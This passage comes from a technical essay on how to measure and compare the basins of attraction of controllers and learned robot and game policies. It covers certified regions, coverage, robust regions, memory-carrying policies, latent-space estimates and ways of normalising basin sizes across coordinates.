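The growing neighbourhoods could also have affected the comparison between controllers. If successes from all three pairings served as centres, the pairing with the most early successes also received the most new starts in and around its basin. The paper's wording could also mean that the 80,979 starts are only those that succeeded in at least one pairing. The three counts add up to 89,079, so in that case at most 8,100 starts succeeded in more than one pairing. The linear-trained controller would then recover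 the lab cart from at least 8,218 starts where the lab-trained one fails. Neither basin would contain the other, and some distributions would favour the linear-trained controller. Counting the starts from which only one of the two controllers recovers would show whether this is the case.

Tests on the physical cart support the published ranking for one realistic distribution. The lab-trained controller kept the pendulum upright when taps tilted it by about 14 degrees, slightly beyond the angles in the box. Without taps, the linear-trained controller failed in three of five runs, and the cart never settled in the other two.

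### Volumes in different numbers of dimensions

Another group of studies reports the volume of a region that a controller provably recovers from. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state and falls along every trajectory, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. If the set where V ≤ c is closed and bounded, and V falls everywhere in it except at the target, then every trajectory that starts in the set stays there and converges to the target, so the set lies inside the basin.

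Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, train a neural controller and a Lyapunov function together. The box of states they train on grows to include the farthest states that successful trajectories visit. They report regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The table compares their average volume for each system with the best earlier result. The last column divides their average volume by the volume of the final training box in an example run. The double integrator is a mass pushed along a line, and PVTOL is a simplified vertical take-off aircraft.

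| System | Dimensions | Best earlier volume | New volume | Ratio | Ratio per axis | Share of training box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 29% |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 20% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | 4.3 | 0.6% |
| PVTOL | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | 2.7 | 0.4% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6,640,000 | 149,000 | 7.3 | 0.2% |

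Volumes in different rows have different units, so only the ratios can be compared across systems, and even those depend on the dimension. Stretching a region by a factor s along each of n axes multiplies its volume by sⁿ, so the n-th root of a volume ratio gives the equivalent stretch per axis. A ratio of 150,000 corresponds to a factor of about 7.3 per axis in six dimensions and would correspond to only 2.7 in twelve. The cart-pole and the PVTOL have similar volume ratios, but the improvement per axis is much larger for the cart-pole.

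Small volume shares need the same correction. The cart-pole region fills 0.6 per cent of its training box, which is the volume of a box with 28 per cent of the training box's width along each of the four axes. This width fraction, the fourth root of the volume share, is only an average over directions, so it does not distinguish a region that grew evenly from one that grew long arms, like the basins of the oscillator ring.

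The cart-pole's share also depends heavily on the choice of box. Training began with a box of ±0.4 in every coordinate, which has a volume of 0.41, and ended with one of ±4.8, ±3.6, ±13.2 and ±13.2, which has a volume of about 48,000. The same region has about 750 times the volume of the first box and less than a hundredth of the volume of the last.

Part of the quadrotor's ratio comes from the boxes too. Earlier methods looked for a region inside a fixed box, which for the quadrotor had a volume of about 2,700. Even if they had certified the whole box, the new region would have been about 2,400 times larger. A method that lets the box grow has an advantage, but the ratio doesn't show that the earlier controllers recover only from the states certified for them.

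The pendulum's reported basin area of 2,947 must count many physical states more than once. The final training box allows angles within ±30 radians, a range of nearly ten full turns, and angular velocities within ±120 radians per second. A single turn covers every physical position, and over that velocity range it has an area of only about 1,500. The controller can tell the repeated states apart because it receives the total angle, and it will unwind a pendulum that has gone round twice. A controller whose angle sensor resets after each turn could not have a basin that large over the same velocity range, however well it worked.

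### Certified regions and true basins

Unlike a sampled percentage, a certified region gives a lower bound on μ(B) for every perturbation distribution μ, because the region lies inside the basin B and so has probability no greater than μ(B). It gives no upper bound, because states outside it may also recover. If one controller has a certified region ten times larger than another's, the first controller's basin may be larger, or its Lyapunov function may fit its basin better. The ratios reported by Li and colleagues reflect differences in both the controllers and the proofs, because each method trains its own controller and Lyapunov function.

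The strength of the evidence also varies between the rows of their table. For the two-dimensional systems and the cart-pole, a verification program proved that V decreases throughout the region, except in a small set around the target. For the cart-pole, that set is 0.003 per cent of the region by volume, which in four dimensions corresponds to 7 per cent of the region's width. The proof guarantees that trajectories enter this set and stay there, but not that they reach the target.

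For the six-dimensional systems, including the quadrotor with the ratio of 149,000, Li and colleagues searched for states that violate the condition on V and found none. For that quadrotor, they could prove only that trajectories never leave a smaller set around the target. For a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions and has a twelve-dimensional state, the search often found violations, so they relied on simulating more than a million trajectories from the region, all of which converged. The region's volume is about a billion, but no earlier method produced a region for this system, so there is no ratio to report.

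Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, report both a verified region and a simulated basin for the same controllers, which shows how much the two can differ. They study a unicycle following a circle or a wavy line and a planar quadrotor following a circle. The controllers come from a formula, and neural networks are used only to estimate their basins. The formula breaks down in some states, such as zero speed for the unicycle, so a run succeeds only if it converges to the path while avoiding those states and staying inside a box.

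Malik and colleagues simulated 50,000 starts spread evenly over each box of initial states. The unicycle's state consists of two position coordinates, heading and speed. Its box for the circle, which has a radius of 1, covers positions and speeds within ±2 and any heading. The quadrotor's box covers positions and velocities within ±2, thrust from 0 to 4 and any tilt, in units where its mass, gravity and the circle's radius all equal 1.

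| Case | Dimensions | Simulated basin, share of box | Verified region, share of box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 4 | 84.8% | 5.4% |
| Unicycle, wavy line | 4 | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, circle | 6 | 56.2% | 0.00% |

Judging by the simulated basins, the unicycle follows the wavy line more reliably than the circle, although the verified regions alone might suggest the opposite. The simulated shares are not a fair comparison of the two paths' difficulty either, because the wavy line repeats, so the unicycle can't leave the box by travelling along it, while on the circle it can leave in any direction.

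The shares also depend on what counts as the target. Malik and colleagues count a unicycle as successful whether it drives along the path forwards or in reverse. The controller can't switch direction, because it would have to pass through zero speed, and the equations and the box are symmetric between the two directions. If only forward driving counted, the unicycle's basin on the circle would therefore fill 42.4 per cent of the same box instead of 84.8 per cent.

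### What coverage cancels and what it leaves

To score their learned estimates, Malik and colleagues use coverage, the share of the simulated basin that an estimate contains. If E is the estimate and B the basin, coverage is

μ(E∩B) / μ(B),

where μ is uniform over the box. Their estimates cover on average 72.0 per cent of the basin for the circle, 83.4 per cent for the wavy line and 19.1 per cent for the quadrotor. These estimates extend the verified region with a much larger part that they tested only on samples.

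The braking trolley shows what this ratio removes. Its policy stops the trolley in time from any speed below 5 metres per second. Suppose an engineer has proved this only for speeds below 4, and that tests start at 0.1 metres per second.

| Coordinate sampled uniformly | Basin's share, speeds up to 10 m/s | Basin's share, speeds up to 20 m/s | Coverage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 49% | 25% | 80% |
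| Kinetic energy | 25% | 6% | 64% |
| Logarithm of speed | 85% | 74% | 94% |

Raising the top speed adds only starting states from which the controller fails. These count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the ratio, so the coverage stays the same. Changes of unit also cancel, but nonlinear changes of coordinates do not. Here the proof does not cover the fastest safe starting states, which get the most weight when the engineer samples by energy.

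The size of the box doesn't affect the result for the trolley, because the trolley's basin lies well inside the tested range. It still has some effect in the experiments of Malik and colleagues, where leaving the box counts as a failure. With a larger box, some of those failed runs would succeed, which would change the basin itself.

Coverage also depends on dimension. The quadrotor's 19.1 per cent corresponds to 76 per cent of the basin's width along each of six axes. With the same 76 per cent along each of four axes, an estimate would cover 33 per cent. The unicycle's 72.0 per cent on the circle corresponds to 92 per cent per axis, so the quadrotor's estimate is still worse after correcting for dimension, but the gap is smaller than in the raw figures.

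An estimate that contained the whole box would have 100 per cent coverage, so coverage is meaningful only alongside a check for states the estimate wrongly includes. Malik and colleagues found no such states among their 50,000 simulated starts in any of the three cases. They then drew a million new states per case, combined the estimates from four training runs, and found one wrongly included state in each case.

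With that check in place, coverage is a good way to compare methods of estimating the same basin. Two earlier neural methods covered at most 11.3, 4.0 and 0.0 per cent in the three cases. Coverage can't rank controllers, however, because the size of the basin cancels out, so a controller that hardly ever recovers could have an estimate with perfect coverage.

### Convergence under every allowed disturbance

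*Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures a stricter kind of region, the robust region of attraction, which it defines as the set of states that converge to the target under every disturbance within stated limits. These disturbances can change over time and act throughout the run, whereas a basin test usually disturbs only the starting state.

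Their ten-dimensional example shows how much the requirement matters. It has no controller, and each coordinate follows

ẋᵢ = −xᵢ + δxᵢ²,

where the disturbance δ lies between −1 and 1. Wang and colleagues sample states from the box with every coordinate within ±1.5. Without a disturbance, every state converges to zero. If δ stays at 1, a coordinate above 1 grows without limit, so convergence requires all ten to start below 1. If δ stays at −1, they must all start above −1. The robust region is therefore the cube in which every coordinate lies strictly between −1 and 1.

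| Disturbance | Share of starts in the box that converge |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Constant, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 for each run | 81% |
| Constant at 1 | 16% |
| Every allowed disturbance | 1.7% |

All four figures use the same equations, coordinates, box and uniform distribution of starts. Random testing would give about 81 per cent, so finding the robust region requires searching for the most harmful disturbance from each state. Wang and colleagues train a neural network to do this. Its results agree closely with those of a standard grid method on a reversed Van der Pol oscillator and a pendulum with a fixed linear controller, both two-dimensional.

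The final figure is also small partly because the state space has ten dimensions. The robust region is two-thirds as wide as the box along every axis, so it fills only 1.7 per cent of the box, whereas in two dimensions it would fill 44 per cent.

The definition works only if the disturbance vanishes at the target, as δxᵢ² does. A steady wind against the self-balancing scooter doesn't vanish when the rider is upright, so a policy that pushes in proportion to z would come to rest at a slight lean. No starting state would converge to exactly upright, and the robust region would be empty. For such disturbances, the tester has to accept a range of final states as the target, and the width of that range affects the measured size.

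If the allowed disturbances include zero disturbance, the robust region lies inside the ordinary basin. A controller whose robust region fills 2 per cent of a box may therefore be better than one whose ordinary basin fills 50 per cent of the same box. To compare the two controllers, a tester would have to measure both under the same set of disturbances.

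## Policies that act on images or carry memory: what counts as a state

A controller that receives positions and velocities has an obvious state space. Many trained policies instead receive camera images or a video game's screen, and many carry memory from one step to the next. These policies also have basins of attraction, but their state includes both the simulator's variables and any memory the policy carries, so an image alone doesn't specify it. A tester who sets only part of the state leaves the rest at default values, which affect the measured basin size.

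### What the state contains

An image is not a state in the sense that a basin requires, because it does not determine what happens next. A photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is swinging. A rising pendulum and a falling one can therefore give the same picture, even when one is inside the basin and the other is outside it. Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) note in *V-MORALS* that several futures could follow a single frame.

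Policies usually make up for this by remembering. Let s be the simulator's state, o the image and m the policy's memory. One step of the closed loop is then

o(t) = φ(s(t)),

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(o(t), m(t))),

m(t+1) = h(o(t), m(t)),

where φ draws the image and h updates the memory. The state of the closed-loop system is the pair (s, m). The image needs no entry of its own, because s determines it.

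In some policies, m is the last few frames. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues trained agents on the current greyscale frame of a video game and the three before it. In a recurrent network, m is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and that can retain information from the whole run.

### Changing a pixel and changing the state

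Suppose a tester alters one pixel in the frame at time t. The policy computes its action from the altered frame and stores that frame in memory. The simulator then computes s(t+1) from s(t) and the action alone, and renders a new frame without the alteration. The altered pixel can therefore affect the future only through the action and the memory.

With a four-frame input, the altered frame can directly influence at most four actions. If none of those actions changes, the run continues exactly as it would have with the original frame. A recurrent memory can preserve the frame's influence for longer. Moving the pendulum by one degree, however, changes s, so later frames will show the consequences whatever the policy does.

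If the tester recolours the pendulum in every frame, they replace φ and create a new closed-loop system with its own basin. Comparing success rates before and after the change therefore compares two basins rather than two starting states in one basin.

### Why the basin has no volume in pixel space

A basin's volume in the space of images is uninformative when the images depend on only a few variables. Suppose a policy receives two consecutive frames of a pendulum, each 100 by 100 pixels, so its input has 20,000 coordinates. Each frame depends only on the pendulum's angle, so a pair of frames depends on just two numbers, and all the possible pairs form a two-dimensional surface. The basin and the set of states from which the policy fails are both parts of this surface, so both have zero volume in the 20,000-dimensional space. Rescaling the brightness doesn't help, because a set with zero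 volume still has zero volume after any smooth change of coordinates.

Real cameras record a finite number of grey levels, so the share of possible frame pairs that show a pendulum is tiny rather than zero. With 256 levels there are about 10⁴⁸¹⁶⁵ possible pairs, and a simulator that stores the angle and its rate as 64-bit numbers can produce at most about 10³⁸ of them. Random pixels will almost never form a picture of a pendulum. Witty and colleagues define their set of states by the game's own variables for a similar reason, and they would not expect any agent to play well from random pixels.

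The same thing happens with much shorter lists of numbers. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *MORALS*, describe a pendulum by the position and velocity of its mass, [x, y, ẋ, ẏ]. A rod of length l imposes two conditions,

x² + y² = l²,  xẋ + yẏ = 0,

which leave a two-dimensional surface in four dimensions. Almost every point drawn uniformly from a four-dimensional box describes a rod of the wrong length.

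Measuring area on the surface gives a positive number, but it brings back the dependence on units. With θ for the angle and ω for its rate, the area of a small patch is

l²√(1 + ω²) dθ dω.

A state at 10 radians per second counts about ten times as much as a state at rest if the engineer records time in seconds, but almost the same if the engineer uses milliseconds. Area on a surface of images similarly depends on the camera. When the camera views the pendulum from an oblique angle, the same movement changes fewer pixels in some positions than in others, and those positions count for less.

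### Three ways to start a policy with memory

A tester who samples simulator states must also decide what the policy's memory contains. Common choices are to reset the memory, fill it with a few normal steps, or alter the simulator state mid-run and leave the memory unchanged.

Suppose the self-balancing scooter's policy receives only the tilt, in one frame every tenth of a second. It computes the tilt rate from the current frame, the previous frame and its own last push, then pushes as hard as needed, up to the motor's limit. If it has no previous frame, it doesn't push. Once it has accurate values for all three, the scooter recovers whenever z = θ + θ̇/λ lies within ±0.2.

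After a reset, the scooter falls freely for a tenth of a second until the policy receives a second frame. In that time z grows by a factor of e^0.3, or 1.35, so the policy recovers only if |z| starts below 0.148. If the memory holds what a normal run would have left there, the limit is the full 0.2.

In the mid-run test, the scooter stands upright and still until the tester suddenly gives it a new tilt and tilt rate. The policy compares the new frame with the stored upright one, estimates that the scooter is falling very fast in the direction of its lean, and pushes hard against the lean. This push is right for a scooter that is falling that way, but it can tip over one that leans forward while swinging back. For forward leans, the policy recovers only if z lies between −0.096 and 0.2.

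| Memory at the start | Probability of recovery |
|---|---|
| Reset | 0.60 |
| Filled by normal steps | 0.75 |
| Kept from an upright scooter | 0.68 |

All three rows use the same policy and draw the tilt uniformly within ±0.2 radians and the rate within ±0.6 radians per second. Their distributions over the full state (s, m) differ.

Resetting the memory restricts the test to a slice of the state space. Marti and Leonel's maps at a fixed shaking phase were also slices, and one basin looked three times too large in them. The reset slice is the right one for predicting what happens when someone switches the policy on, but a mid-run change better represents a sudden shove.

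Filling the memory during a warm-up suits states that the system reaches in ordinary runs. But the policy acts during the warm-up, so the test begins from the state the system has reached when it ends. If the tester discards runs that fail before then, the remaining starts are easier than the ones originally drawn.

Witty and colleagues describe ways to fill the memory that don't rely only on the tested agent's normal behaviour. They let an agent play for 100 to 900 steps and then made it take 10 or 20 random actions. They also gave it control partway through games started by people or other agents. The stored frames then match the current position, although the agent might never have reached it by itself.

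OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) directly tests the memory of a recurrent policy. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip a cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. Wiping the memory after the 10th and 30th flips slowed the hand again, but by less than at the start of a trial, and hardly any trials failed. The report attributes the smaller slowdown to the cube already being in a good position, whereas each trial starts with it in a random one. Wiping the memory mid-trial is therefore a different test from starting with an empty memory, because the simulator state also differs.

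In another version, OpenAI drew new values for the simulated physics but left the cube, the hand and the memory unchanged. The policy failed more often than it did after a memory wipe. The report attributes this to the policy acting on what it had learned about the old physics, which would make an outdated memory more harmful than an empty one. That is plausible, but the new physics may also have been harder, because trials that had survived ten flips had probably received favourable physics and a fresh draw would on average be worse. Changing the physics and wiping the memory at the same time would separate the two effects.

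The experiments also suggest how long a warm-up has to be. A small network could predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger than average, and was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Most of the information about size entered the memory within five seconds, or about 60 steps. A policy that stores three past frames needs a warm-up of only three steps.

### States that the environment never reaches

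Editing a simulator can also produce states that would never occur in a normal run. Witty and colleagues call a state reachable if at least one policy, starting from the environment's usual starting states, would encounter it with more than some small probability. They call all other states unreachable, and divide the reachable ones into those the tested agent visits and those it doesn't.

The researchers tested an agent on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player fills in line segments by walking along them and avoids five enemies. They rebuilt the game so that they could edit the board before play began. In one example, filling in a single segment in advance left the agent slightly less to do, yet its reward fell by a factor of about ten. When they filled in up to four segments, or started the player somewhere new, the agent mostly stood still and often finished without completing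 any segments.

Separate agents were trained on each kind of edit to check that the edited games were still playable. These agents earned 77 per cent of the normal reward with filled segments and 90 per cent with new starting positions, so the original agent's failures on those edits were not due to the games being unplayable. With enemies removed, even the agent trained on that edit earned only 14 per cent, so a low score there is weak evidence of how well the original agent generalizes.

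Unreachable states should get no weight in the perturbation distribution when the goal is to estimate the chance of recovery from ordinary disturbances. But they are very useful for testing whether an agent has learned the game or only a route through it. Pooling them with ordinary starts produces a success rate that isn't useful for either purpose.

Reachability also applies to the pair (s, m). In the scooter's mid-run test, the stored frame shows the scooter upright, and the current frame may show it leaning 11 degrees. Each frame is ordinary on its own, but no run would produce them consecutively without an outside shove.

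Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made edits of this kind on a larger scale. Their software, HackAtari, rewrites the memory of Atari games while they run, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. From the point of view of basins, the variations do different things:

- Shifting the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels changes the starting state s.
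- Recolouring an object changes φ, the way in which the state becomes an image.
- Stopping all the cars in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, changes the dynamics f. So does freezing the opponent in Pong whenever the ball moves towards the agent.

Only shifting the shields tests the basin of the original system, because the other edits create a new system and test the old policy in it.

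Blüml and colleagues mostly chose edits that should make the games easier. On 15 games with one variation each, human players improved on 13 and got worse on two. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned directly from pixels, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels were insensitive to colour changes, but most still did badly when the gameplay changed. The results are good evidence that these agents relied on incidental details of their training games. They can't be converted into basin sizes, because most of the edits changed more than the starting state.

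The line between state and dynamics is partly a matter of convention, though. If we count the cars' speed as a state coordinate that never changes, a game with stopped cars is an unreachable starting state of the same system. *Explore-Go* (2024) treats background colour this way. It argues that training an agent on more of the reachable states makes it less likely to rely on an accidental link between colour and the right action, and so more likely to cope with a new colour. Adding the coordinate doesn't change the basin at the usual speed or colour, but a single overall size now requires a distribution over speeds or colours, which the original game doesn't supply.

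### When the starting state is a whole history

Physicists face the problem of choosing a memory in its purest form when they study systems with delays. The Mackey–Glass equation, a model of blood-cell regulation, is

dx/dt = αx(t−Γ) / (1 + x(t−Γ)ⁿ) − x(t).

The rate of production depends on the concentration x at a time Γ earlier. Solving the equation forward from time zero therefore requires every value of x over the preceding interval of length Γ, so the starting state is a function and the state space has infinitely many dimensions.

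The space of histories is infinite-dimensional, so it has no uniform distribution, even on a bounded region. In such a space, a ball of radius 1 has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4. A uniform measure would give all the small balls the same measure, which must be zero if the large ball's measure is finite. That leaves no probability to spread over the large ball. A uniform distribution does exist on a box of positions and velocities once the tester has chosen the coordinates, but for histories the tester has to choose a family of functions first.

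Leng, Lin and Kurths (2016), in *Basin stability in delayed dynamics*, write each history as a sum of n standard curves and draw the n coefficients uniformly from a box. They increase n and widen the box until the estimated basin stability stops changing much, though they have no proof that it must settle. They tried three families of curves, with 20 curves each, on a model of two neurons with four stable resting states. With all three families, two of the four basins shrank almost to nothing as the delay grew. But the estimated basin sizes differed between families, and Leng and colleagues say that anyone who needs the exact value should state which family they used.

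*Basin stability for chimera states* uses a much narrower family of histories for a network of 100 oscillators. Each oscillator's history is a random multiple of the same fixed curve, so one number specifies the whole history. *Consequences of delays and imperfect implementation of isolation in epidemic control* admits only biologically relevant histories, much as someone testing a policy might leave out unreachable states.

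Tarigo, Stari and Martí (2024), in *Basin of attraction organization in infinite-dimensional delayed systems*, replaced the Mackey–Glass history with 396 values at equally spaced times. They mapped basins for histories of the form A sin(2πt) + c, varying A and c. For one setting with A = 0.2, changing c from 1.70 to 1.69 sent the system to a different repeating cycle. They warn that such maps depend heavily on the chosen family of histories. *Basin entropy as an indicator of a bifurcation in a time-delayed system* (2024) also reports that the measured intermixing of basins can differ greatly between initial functions.

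To avoid this dependence, Tarigo and colleagues drew the 396 values uniformly between 0 and 2. They found up to 16 attractors for some settings. Where the count was highest, the basin of a chaotic attractor filled nearly all of the sampled volume, so the basins were hardly intermixed.

Uniform draws of this kind are also a peculiar family. If the values are independent, nearly every history jumps wildly and has an average between 0.9 and 1.1. A history that stays near 0.5 practically never occurs, though a real concentration could easily behave that way. A finer time grid makes this worse, because the equation adds up the effects of many past values, and the random jumps increasingly cancel as the number of values grows. In the limit, the starts differ in effect only in their most recent value.

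Testing a policy with a long memory raises a similar problem. Sampling a recurrent memory uniformly from a box would mostly give memories that no experience could have produced. Running the policy for a while gives realistic ones, but their distribution then depends on the policy.

### Estimating a basin in a latent space

For systems with many dimensions, some roboticists compress the state and then look for basins in the compressed space. They build on a method from *Morse Graphs* (Vieira, Granados and colleagues, 2022), which was developed for ordinary state coordinates. The method divides the state space into cells and records which cells lead to which. On a pendulum with a standard linear controller, it recovered 97 per cent of the true region of attraction from 120,000 simulation steps, while a neural-network method needed 667 million steps to reach 98 per cent. But the number of cells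 grows exponentially with the dimension, so the method cannot handle a humanoid robot with 67 state variables.

MORALS moves the grid into a latent space:

1. Record many runs of the controlled robot, and note which ones succeed.
2. Train three neural networks together. An encoder turns each state into a point of the latent space, usually with two coordinates. A decoder reconstructs the state from that point. A latent dynamics network predicts where the point will be a short time later.
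3. Divide the latent space, the square [−1, 1]² or in general the cube [−1, 1]^d, into cells. Keep only the cells that contain encoded data, and their immediate neighbours.
4. Move the corners of each cell forward with the latent dynamics network. Draw a ball around each predicted point to allow for the other points in the cell, and draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that a ball touches.
5. Merge any cells that can all reach one another into a single node. The nodes in which the system can stay or circulate, together with the routes between them, form the Morse graph. A node with no way out represents an attractor.
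6. Label an attractor as a success if the final states of successful runs land in it. Its region of attraction consists of the cells from which the arrows lead to it and to no other attractor.

To classify a new state, one encodes it and checks which region it falls in.

V-MORALS applies the same steps to images. It reduces each image to a black-and-white silhouette and encodes a short sequence of frames instead of one, so that the code can reflect motion. Its test starts are the opening frames of recorded runs, so each start has a memory filled by normal steps. But the frames show only the robot, not its controller's memory, so two starts with the same frames but different recurrent memories would receive the same code, even if one succeeded and the other failed.

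Both papers report precision (P), the share of predicted successes that succeed, and recall (R), the share of actual successes that the method predicts. The F-score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives F-scores for MORALS, which receives the true state, and V-MORALS, which receives images.

| System | MORALS, 2 latent dimensions | V-MORALS, 2 | V-MORALS, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, linear controller | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
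| Cart-pole, linear controller | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| Cart-pole, image-based controller | – | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | – | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

A third latent dimension helped V-MORALS on every system. With fewer latent dimensions than the state has, a continuous encoder must give some different states the same code, and if one of them succeeds and another fails, the method gets at least one wrong. The cart-pole has four state dimensions, so even three latent dimensions can't separate all of its states. The approach is workable because a controller often drives the robot towards a smaller set of states, which may need fewer coordinates.

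F-scores also depend on how often the controller succeeds. If a share p of the test starts succeed, always predicting success gives precision p and recall 1, so the F-score is 2p/(1 + p). In the MORALS data, 15–35 per cent of starts succeeded for the pendulum and the cart-pole, so always predicting success would score between 0.26 and 0.52. For the humanoid and a three-fingered robot hand, 80–90 per cent succeeded, so it would score between 0.89 and 0.95. The F-score of 0.89 for the pendulum is therefore a much better result than the 0.91 for the humanoid.

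The humanoid's results with three latent dimensions confirm this. MORALS scored 0.94, but Vieira and colleagues explain that it had returned the entire valid latent space as the region of success. Its precision of 89 per cent was therefore just the success rate, and this trivial method beat the two-dimensional analysis. The published precision and recall imply that the two-dimensional region also contained roughly 70 per cent of the failing starts. V-MORALS drew on the same dataset. If its humanoid succeeded equally often, its improved score of 0.84 is also below what the trivial method would get. It classified no failures as successes, but it missed 27 per cent of the successes. On the cart-pole with a linear controller, the rise from 0.29 to 0.81 is a real gain, because 0.29 is about what the trivial method would get.

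Adding random noise to the images reduced V-MORALS's humanoid scores to 0.26 with two latent dimensions and 0.30 with three. The noise affected the images used for the analysis but not the robot's behaviour, so the estimate got worse while the basin stayed the same.

### Latent area and classified starts

The share of a latent map's coloured area where the policy succeeds is a poor measure of the basin's size, because it depends on the choice of latent coordinates. Let g be any smooth invertible map of the latent space to itself. If one applies g after the encoder, applies its inverse before the decoder, and adjusts the latent dynamics to match, every reconstruction stays the same and every perfect prediction stays perfect. The areas can still change a great deal, by the change-of-variables rule.

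The method's design also stretches the latent space unevenly. Both versions pass the encoder's output through tanh, which keeps each coordinate between −1 and 1 by compressing large values. Suppose one encoder represents the scooter's z as tanh(z) and another as tanh(10z). Both preserve all the information about z, but for z between −0.4 and 0.4, the basin |z| < 0.2 covers 52 per cent of the first encoder's latent range and 96 per cent of the second's.

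V-MORALS adds a training penalty that pulls successful runs together, pulls failed runs together, and pushes the two groups apart. The clusters' areas therefore depend on the penalty's strength as well as the robot's behaviour. MORALS can use a milder version that separates only the final states. On the pendulum, this version cut recall from 85 to 59 per cent, though Vieira and colleagues call its effect minimal.

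Training also starts from random network weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different maps. Vieira and colleagues restarted any run that found fewer than two attractors. This is reasonable if the controller is known to fail from some starting states, but if it always succeeds, one attractor would be the correct result and the rule would discard every run that found it.

Even with a trained encoder, the region depends on how conservative the analysis is. With the same controller, doubling the parameter that sets the size of the balls in step 4 cut recall on the humanoid from 91 to 56 per cent, and doubling it again lowered recall to 48 per cent.

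The size of a basin B can be estimated by drawing starts from a distribution μ, encoding them, and finding the fraction that fall in the latent region classified as successful. This fraction estimates μ(B), though any classifier errors carry over into the estimate. Stretching the latent space changes the region's area but not the fraction, because the encoded points move with the region.

Precision (P) and recall (R) determine the error in such a count, because the predicted number of successes is R/P times the true number. For V-MORALS with three latent dimensions on the linearly controlled cart-pole, the ratio is 0.68, so the count would underestimate the basin probability by about a third. For V-MORALS with two latent dimensions on the humanoid, it is 0.42. For MORALS on the humanoid, the ratio is 1, so the count would give the right size despite the failing starts inside the region, because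 an equal number of successful starts lay outside it.

Counting the successes in a labelled set of test runs is enough to estimate the basin probability, without a latent space. A learned region is useful for predicting the outcomes of new starts without running the robot.

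## Ways of making basin sizes comparable

At least seven methods tie a basin's size to something more stable than one tester's choice of coordinates. Ideally, a method would give the same size in any units and any coordinates, treat two policies in one environment alike, and still give a meaningful comparison when the environments differ. The table rates each method on these four criteria.

| Method | Same in any units | Same in nonlinear coordinates | Fair between policies in one environment | Meaningful between environments |
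|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a fixed box | Yes, with converted limits | Only with a converted distribution | Relative to the box | No |
| Distance scaled by the covariance of observed states | Yes | No | Only with one shared covariance | Rarely |
| Probability under the environment's start distribution | Yes | Yes | Relative to those starts | No |
| Recovery from pushes of stated force and duration | Yes | Yes | Relative to those pushes | For similar bodies, after scaling |
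| Share of recoverable states | Yes | Only with a converted distribution | Relative to the distribution | Partly |
| Ratio to a baseline policy | Yes | Only with a converted distribution | Relative to the distribution | Only with equally good baselines |
| Range over a declared family of distributions | Yes | Only with a converted family | Yes, if one policy leads throughout | Only with matching families |

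Converting a distribution here means using its push-forward, so that every set of states keeps its probability.

### Fixed boxes and start distributions

The simplest option is a box with stated units, because anyone can convert its limits to other units without changing the result. Nonlinear changes of coordinates also leave the result unchanged if the report names the variable that was uniformly distributed, since others can then convert the distribution too. For machines, canonical volume can replace ordinary volume inside the box, but someone still has to choose the box. The trolley's 49 per cent and the scooter's 75 per cent can't be compared, because no rule relates one box to the other.

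Many environments already define a distribution from which the simulator draws starting states. A tester can use it without choosing coordinates, and can store the drawn states for others to reuse. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid stood up in 93.4 per cent of 10,000 trials, from poses that included squatting, kneeling, sitting and lying on its back. The standard error is only 0.25 percentage points, but a different mix of poses could change the success rate by much more if the humanoid recovers more easily from a squat than from lying on its back.

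The start distribution may also be too narrow to reveal much about the basin, as in many standard benchmarks. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, Van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) trained controllers for the humanoid robot Digit in episodes that always began in a default standing position. Any controller able to stand would succeed from that position.

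### Scaling by the spread of observed states

Recorded data can also set the scale. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of states recorded from the system, which holds the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The scaled distance from the target x* to a state x is

d(x) = √((x − x*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x*)).

With a single coordinate, this is the distance in standard deviations. Now suppose that someone changes the units or mixes the coordinates linearly, so that every x becomes Ax for an invertible matrix A. The covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ. Writing v for x − x*,

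(Av)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = vᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹Av = vᵀΣ⁻¹v,

so the distance stays the same. Volume divided by √det Σ also stays the same, because both quantities grow by the factor |det A|.

This removes the need to compare metres with kelvin in the two-policy example. Policy A recovers from displacements below 1 metre and temperature deviations below 8 kelvin, and policy B from displacements below 3 metres and temperature deviations below 2 kelvin. If displacement and temperature are uncorrelated in the recorded states and have standard deviations of 1 metre and 3 kelvin, the distance to threshold is 1 for A and 0.67 for B, whether displacement is recorded in metres or centimetres. The same scaling could supply the weights that Alvares and Banerjee set to one in each coordinate's own unit.

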